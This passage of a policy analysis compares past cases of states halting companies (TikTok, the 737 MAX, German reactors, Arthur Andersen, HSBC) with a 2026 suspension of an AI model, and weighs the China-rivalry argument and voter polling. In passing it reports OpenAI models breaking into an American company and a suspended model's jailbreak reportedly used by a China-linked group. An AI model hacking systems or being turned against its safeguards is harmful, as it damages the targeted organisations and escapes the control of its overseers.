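The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that business can block a policy without anyone lobbying against it. In a market economy, private owners decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. A government can tax or regulate them, but it generally can't order them to expand. If a new rule cuts expected profits, each company invests a little less for its own reasons. Unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Officials who expect this drop the rule before anyone complains.

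Political scientists call this structural power, meaning the influence business has because the economy depends on its decisions. Many had treated companies as one interest group among several, alongside unions and churches. Lindblom's earlier book *Politics and Markets* (1977) argued that these groups are not equal, and The New York Review of Books agreed in its review. Churches and companies can both campaign against a law, but a law that companies dislike can also lead to job losses.

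Structural power would raise *D*, what the decision-maker would personally lose by stopping a company, even if that company had no lobbyists. Structural power is also hard to detect, because there is no record of policies that officials never propose.

A single AI company probably has less of this power than its valuation suggests. If the government closed Anthropic, customers and investors could move to OpenAI or Google, and total investment might barely fall. If it stopped the whole industry, much of that investment would have nowhere similar to go. Officials also get a faster warning than Lindblom described, because share prices can fall within minutes of an announcement, while employers take months to cut jobs.

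Critics of the theory reply that business often loses. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), David Vogel pointed out that Congress passed a wave of environmental and safety laws around 1970 despite industry opposition. He argued that business has less influence when the economy is strong enough for voters to take growth for granted. Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), found that managers mostly get their way on technical questions that the public ignores, but lose that advantage once voters pay attention.

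Business unity also affects political influence, but a united industry does not necessarily get its way. Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that the issues that unite American business also tend to be the ones the public notices, and that Congress mostly follows public opinion on these issues. The AI industry is divided: Amazon's warning led to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and AI companies' founders have funded political groups on opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

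### TikTok and the power of users

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop carrying TikTok. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January.

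TikTok had about 170 million American users. It went offline on the evening of 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the ban. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance handed control of the American business to a group of mostly American investors and kept just under 20%.

Trump's record is fairly good evidence that the political consequences of a ban affected the decision. He tried to ban TikTok in August 2020. By January 2025 he had more than 14 million followers on the app and credited it with helping him win young voters. ByteDance still owned it, but Trump now had more to lose by banning it. Other explanations are possible. Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, had a large investment in ByteDance, and Trump may have wanted time to negotiate a sale.

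Public support for a TikTok ban also fell as the ban became more likely. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults supported one in March 2023 but only 32% in mid-2024. Support for suspending a popular chatbot could fall in the same way once users realise what they would lose.

TikTok's users had more to lose than most users of an AI model. Instagram and YouTube offered similar videos, but people who made a living on TikTok could not take their followers with them. Someone who loses access to Claude can switch to ChatGPT, and because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, shutting it down would directly affect fewer voters than banning TikTok. ChatGPT, with its hundreds of millions of users, is more like TikTok. The alleged harm from TikTok was also invisible to most users, which made the ban harder to defend.

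Apple and Google did not at first trust Trump's promise not to enforce the law. It allowed fines of $5,000 per user on companies that kept distributing TikTok, up to $850 billion for 170 million users. They returned TikTok to their app stores on 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be punished. An AI company's cloud suppliers might be just as cautious about a law that threatened them with large fines, even if the president said he would not enforce it.

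### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

A state can stop a company's best-selling product without closing the company. Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, said that day that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. American airlines could not fly passengers on the MAX until the FAA lifted its order 20 months later, in November 2020.

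Boeing was one of the largest American exporters, and the MAX was its most important product. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion by most estimates. Boeing halted production for several months in 2020, and Steven Mnuchin, then the Treasury secretary, said this could take as much as half a percentage point off US economic growth that year. The FAA still kept the plane grounded until it approved new software and pilot training.

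The FAA's behaviour before the second crash supports the other side. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency sent pilots a warning and let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a repair. Officials may have thought the warning would be enough for a few months, or been reluctant to ground a new American aircraft. They changed their decision only after a second crash, and after foreign regulators had acted.

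Airlines could not easily replace the MAX because Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, had orders for years ahead, so they kept older planes in service and cancelled flights. AI customers could replace a suspended model much more easily, which should make it easier for a government to suspend a model than to ground an aircraft.

But a plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually establish the cause, while a company hacked with the help of an AI model may never learn which model the attackers used. The FAA also had clear authority to ground an aircraft, and it had engineers who could judge the repair. The United States has no equivalent licensing body for AI.

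A 20-month ban would also reduce the value of an AI model more than that of an aircraft. Boeing could deliver its stored planes after the grounding because airlines still wanted them, but an AI model would be obsolete long before the ban ended.

### Germany's payment for closing nuclear plants

Governments can make a shutdown easier to accept by compensating the owners. In December 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. Three months later, the Fukushima disaster in Japan turned German voters strongly against nuclear power. The government ordered the oldest reactors offline within days. That summer, parliament closed eight of the 17 for good and set closing dates for the other nine. The last three closed in April 2023.

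The owners sued, and in 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state could lawfully end nuclear power but owed the companies some compensation for electricity they could no longer generate under earlier quotas and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, received €1.43 billion of this and dropped an international arbitration claim that its German competitors could not have brought.

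So Germany stopped the reactors first and paid what it owed ten years later. The payment was much smaller than the probable cost to society. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost electricity and their pollution killed people. They concluded that the costs of the phase-out exceeded its benefits unless one greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents.

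If they are right, *S* exceeded *H*, and the government stopped the reactors anyway. Lindblom's theory alone would predict hesitation, because the reactors produced more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010. But voters were frightened, and a state election in Baden-Württemberg was due two weeks after the first closures. Merkel's party lost power there after 58 years, and the Greens took over. Officials may be too ready to stop something when the public wants it stopped.

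For AI, compensation could reduce a company's resistance, but it would also reward companies for building models too dangerous to sell. The state could avoid this by applying the German court's distinction. If officials approved a model before release and later changed their minds, the state could pay for investments the company made in reliance on that approval. A company that hid a danger or ignored warnings would get nothing. The sums need not be huge, since a month's suspension of a leading model cost its developer about $0.68 billion in the earlier example.

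The comparison is weaker when a government has to act quickly. Germany could replace most of its reactors over 12 years because it did not think the remaining plants posed an immediate danger. A government facing an urgent danger from an AI model would have to act before agreeing on a price.

### HSBC, Arthur Andersen and the fear of side effects

Prosecutors also worry about destroying a company by accident. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed amid fraud. Andersen employed about 28,000 people in the United States. Clients left almost at once, since few companies wanted an auditor under indictment. US rules also barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it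 had stopped auditing public companies.

In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. Most of its clients had found new auditors within months, but many employees who had nothing to do with Enron had lost their jobs or savings.

Ten years after Andersen's collapse, prosecutors treated HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, more leniently. HSBC admitted that poor controls had let drug cartels launder at least $881 million through its American business, and that it had broken US sanctions. In December 2012 it agreed to pay $1.92 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. The Justice Department promised to drop the charges if the bank complied with the agreement for five years. A conviction could have led regulators to revoke HSBC's American banking licence.

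A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee said that the department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution, but their superiors had overruled them. British officials had warned Washington that charges could destabilise markets. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. He later said he had been misunderstood, but among the cases here, this one still offers the most direct evidence that officials held back because of a company's size.

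Andersen's collapse may have led prosecutors to overestimate the risk that a conviction will destroy a company. Gabriel Markoff (2013) looked for public companies that had failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. Andersen was an auditor, and auditors are unusually vulnerable because their business depends on their reputation. The French bank BNP Paribas survived pleading guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions, for which it paid nearly $9 billion. Regulators let it keep its licence but stopped it from directly handling some dollar payments for a year.

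An AI company's position probably lies between an auditor's and a bank's. Business customers might leave a company under indictment, as Andersen's clients did, but many would stay if its models still worked and nobody had barred them from buying. More importantly, officials dealing with a dangerous model have options between fining the company and putting it out of business. They can suspend one product, limit who may use it or require new safeguards, and they can reverse any of these if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

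### Conditions that made stopping easier

The table compares these cases with the June 2026 order.

| Case | Speed of substitution | Visible harm | Foreign-owned | Clear power to act | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Fast for viewers, slow for creators | No | Yes | Yes | Left the law unenforced |
| 737 MAX | Years for new planes | Yes | No | Yes | Stopped the product |
| German reactors | Years | Yes, in Japan | Partly | Yes, with compensation | Closed them over 12 years |
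| Arthur Andersen | Months | Yes | No | Yes | Prosecuted |
| HSBC | Slow | Spread across many victims | Yes | Yes | Fined it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Immediate for most users | No | No | Disputed | Suspended it for 18 days |

Foreign ownership doesn't seem to have made US officials much more willing to act against a company. TikTok and HSBC, both foreign-owned, were treated more leniently than Boeing or Andersen. The US government had clear legal power over TikTok and HSBC and still held back, so such power isn't enough to ensure action.

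Visible harm is a better guide to whether governments will act. Officials stopped the MAX, the reactors and Andersen after widely known disasters or scandals. Fable 5 is the exception, probably because so few people relied on it. Six hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a widely used model with a hidden danger would be the hardest to stop.

### The argument from rivalry with China

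American officials have another reason to hesitate over AI, one they did not have with Boeing or Andersen. The argument is that if the United States stops one of its best models, China will catch up. This argument rests on four premises.

1. The country that leads in AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. Stopping an American company or model would cost the United States much of its lead.
3. China would not stop too.
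4. The loss would outweigh the harm avoided.

Trump stated the first premise bluntly in September 2026. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. Two weeks later he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*. He preferred "tremendous self-regulation" by the companies to new federal rules.

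The rivalry argument differs from the other reasons for hesitating because a real loss to the whole country belongs in *S*, not *D*. An official who declines to stop a dangerous model for fear of losing the lead to China could be making a sensible judgment. As an invented example, suppose that stopping a model would avoid an expected harm of 50 and cause disruption of 20 at home, and that losing the lead to China would be a loss of 1,000. If stopping the model makes that loss two percentage points more likely, it adds 20 to *S*, and stopping still has a net benefit of 10. At four percentage points it adds 40, and stopping does more harm than good.

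The result depends heavily on the second premise. That premise is weak when the order covers one model or one company, because other American developers carry on and the suspended company can keep doing research. An industry-wide halt is a harder case. If the United States leads by six months and only its companies stop for six weeks, the lead shrinks by about a quarter. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, as Anthropic has alleged, because they would have less to copy during the halt.

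It is also unclear how long a lead would last. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones on many tasks, and a new model's advantage fades quickly. The first premise is most plausible if AI can greatly speed up its own development, so that a small lead grows. Anthropic is betting on this in its business plan, but it would also make losing control of a model more dangerous.

Those who favour stopping reply that a dangerous model does not give a country an advantage over its rivals. OpenAI's models broke into an American company in July 2026, which did nothing to help the United States against China. A model with weak safeguards may even help China. One reported reason for the June order to take Fable 5 offline was a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the model's jailbreak.

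The reply is weaker for a model that its owner can control and that is dangerous only to others. An army values a system that finds flaws in enemy networks for the same reason that everyone else worries about it. But a government can withdraw such a model from the public and keep using it itself, so the rivalry argument is much stronger against halting research than against restricting sales.

The third premise is open to negotiation. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump said he had not wanted to do anything because the United States was ahead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, citing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans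 must always take part in military decisions made with AI. They did not put that promise in a written statement, and it would not slow anyone's development of new models.

Washington can also protect its lead by slowing China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November the government moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. If such controls delay China by as many weeks as a pause delays the United States, the lead stays the same. But the government has not always treated the lead as decisive. VOA notes that Washington has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

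Some American legislators reject the argument altogether. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wrote in late November that Congress could not wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer about losing control of such systems. She would need to answer the third premise, because an American pause would not bind Chinese companies.

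### What voters wanted in 2026

In Lindblom's account, officials fear voters who have lost their jobs, but they may also have reason to fear voters who think the government has failed to control a dangerous industry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 64% of American adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. It also reports that 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

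Voters seem to care less about the race with China than Trump does. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But in another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The two results are compatible because people can want the United States to stay ahead without considering it a high priority.

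Support for a complete stop depends on the wording, and a temporary halt with a condition attached draws much more support than a permanent one. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

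These polls are not good evidence of how voters would react if officials switched off ChatGPT, because they asked about the industry in general rather than a product that respondents use. Support for a ban can shrink when people realise what they would lose, as happened with TikTok.

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in the 3 November elections (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). AI was probably a small part of the reason. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The two questions differed, because a voter can have many major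 factors but only one main reason.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills reports. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules.

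People who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills or water, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would support suspending a model. They do suggest that promised investment no longer guarantees local support. Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas both became more sceptical of data centres before seeking re-election, which Shapiro won and Abbott lost.

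The industry's political spending had mixed results. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two large groups. Public First, which supports stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those 41 were in safe seats, so the higher success rate doesn't show voters preferred lighter rules.

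Campaign spending by the AI industry probably still deters some legislators from regulating it. In June, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat him, even though Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Other legislators will have noticed his defeat. However, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's spending.

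Greater support for AI regulation in Congress would not quickly lead to a law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Before the election, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation was unlikely until after a serious incident.

The president can use existing powers without a new vote in Congress, and the election does not seem to have changed Trump's public position. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard reported the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would extend his objection to strict domestic rules as well as international ones. In the same speech, Trump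 said that AI had "some bad elements" that the government had to manage very carefully.
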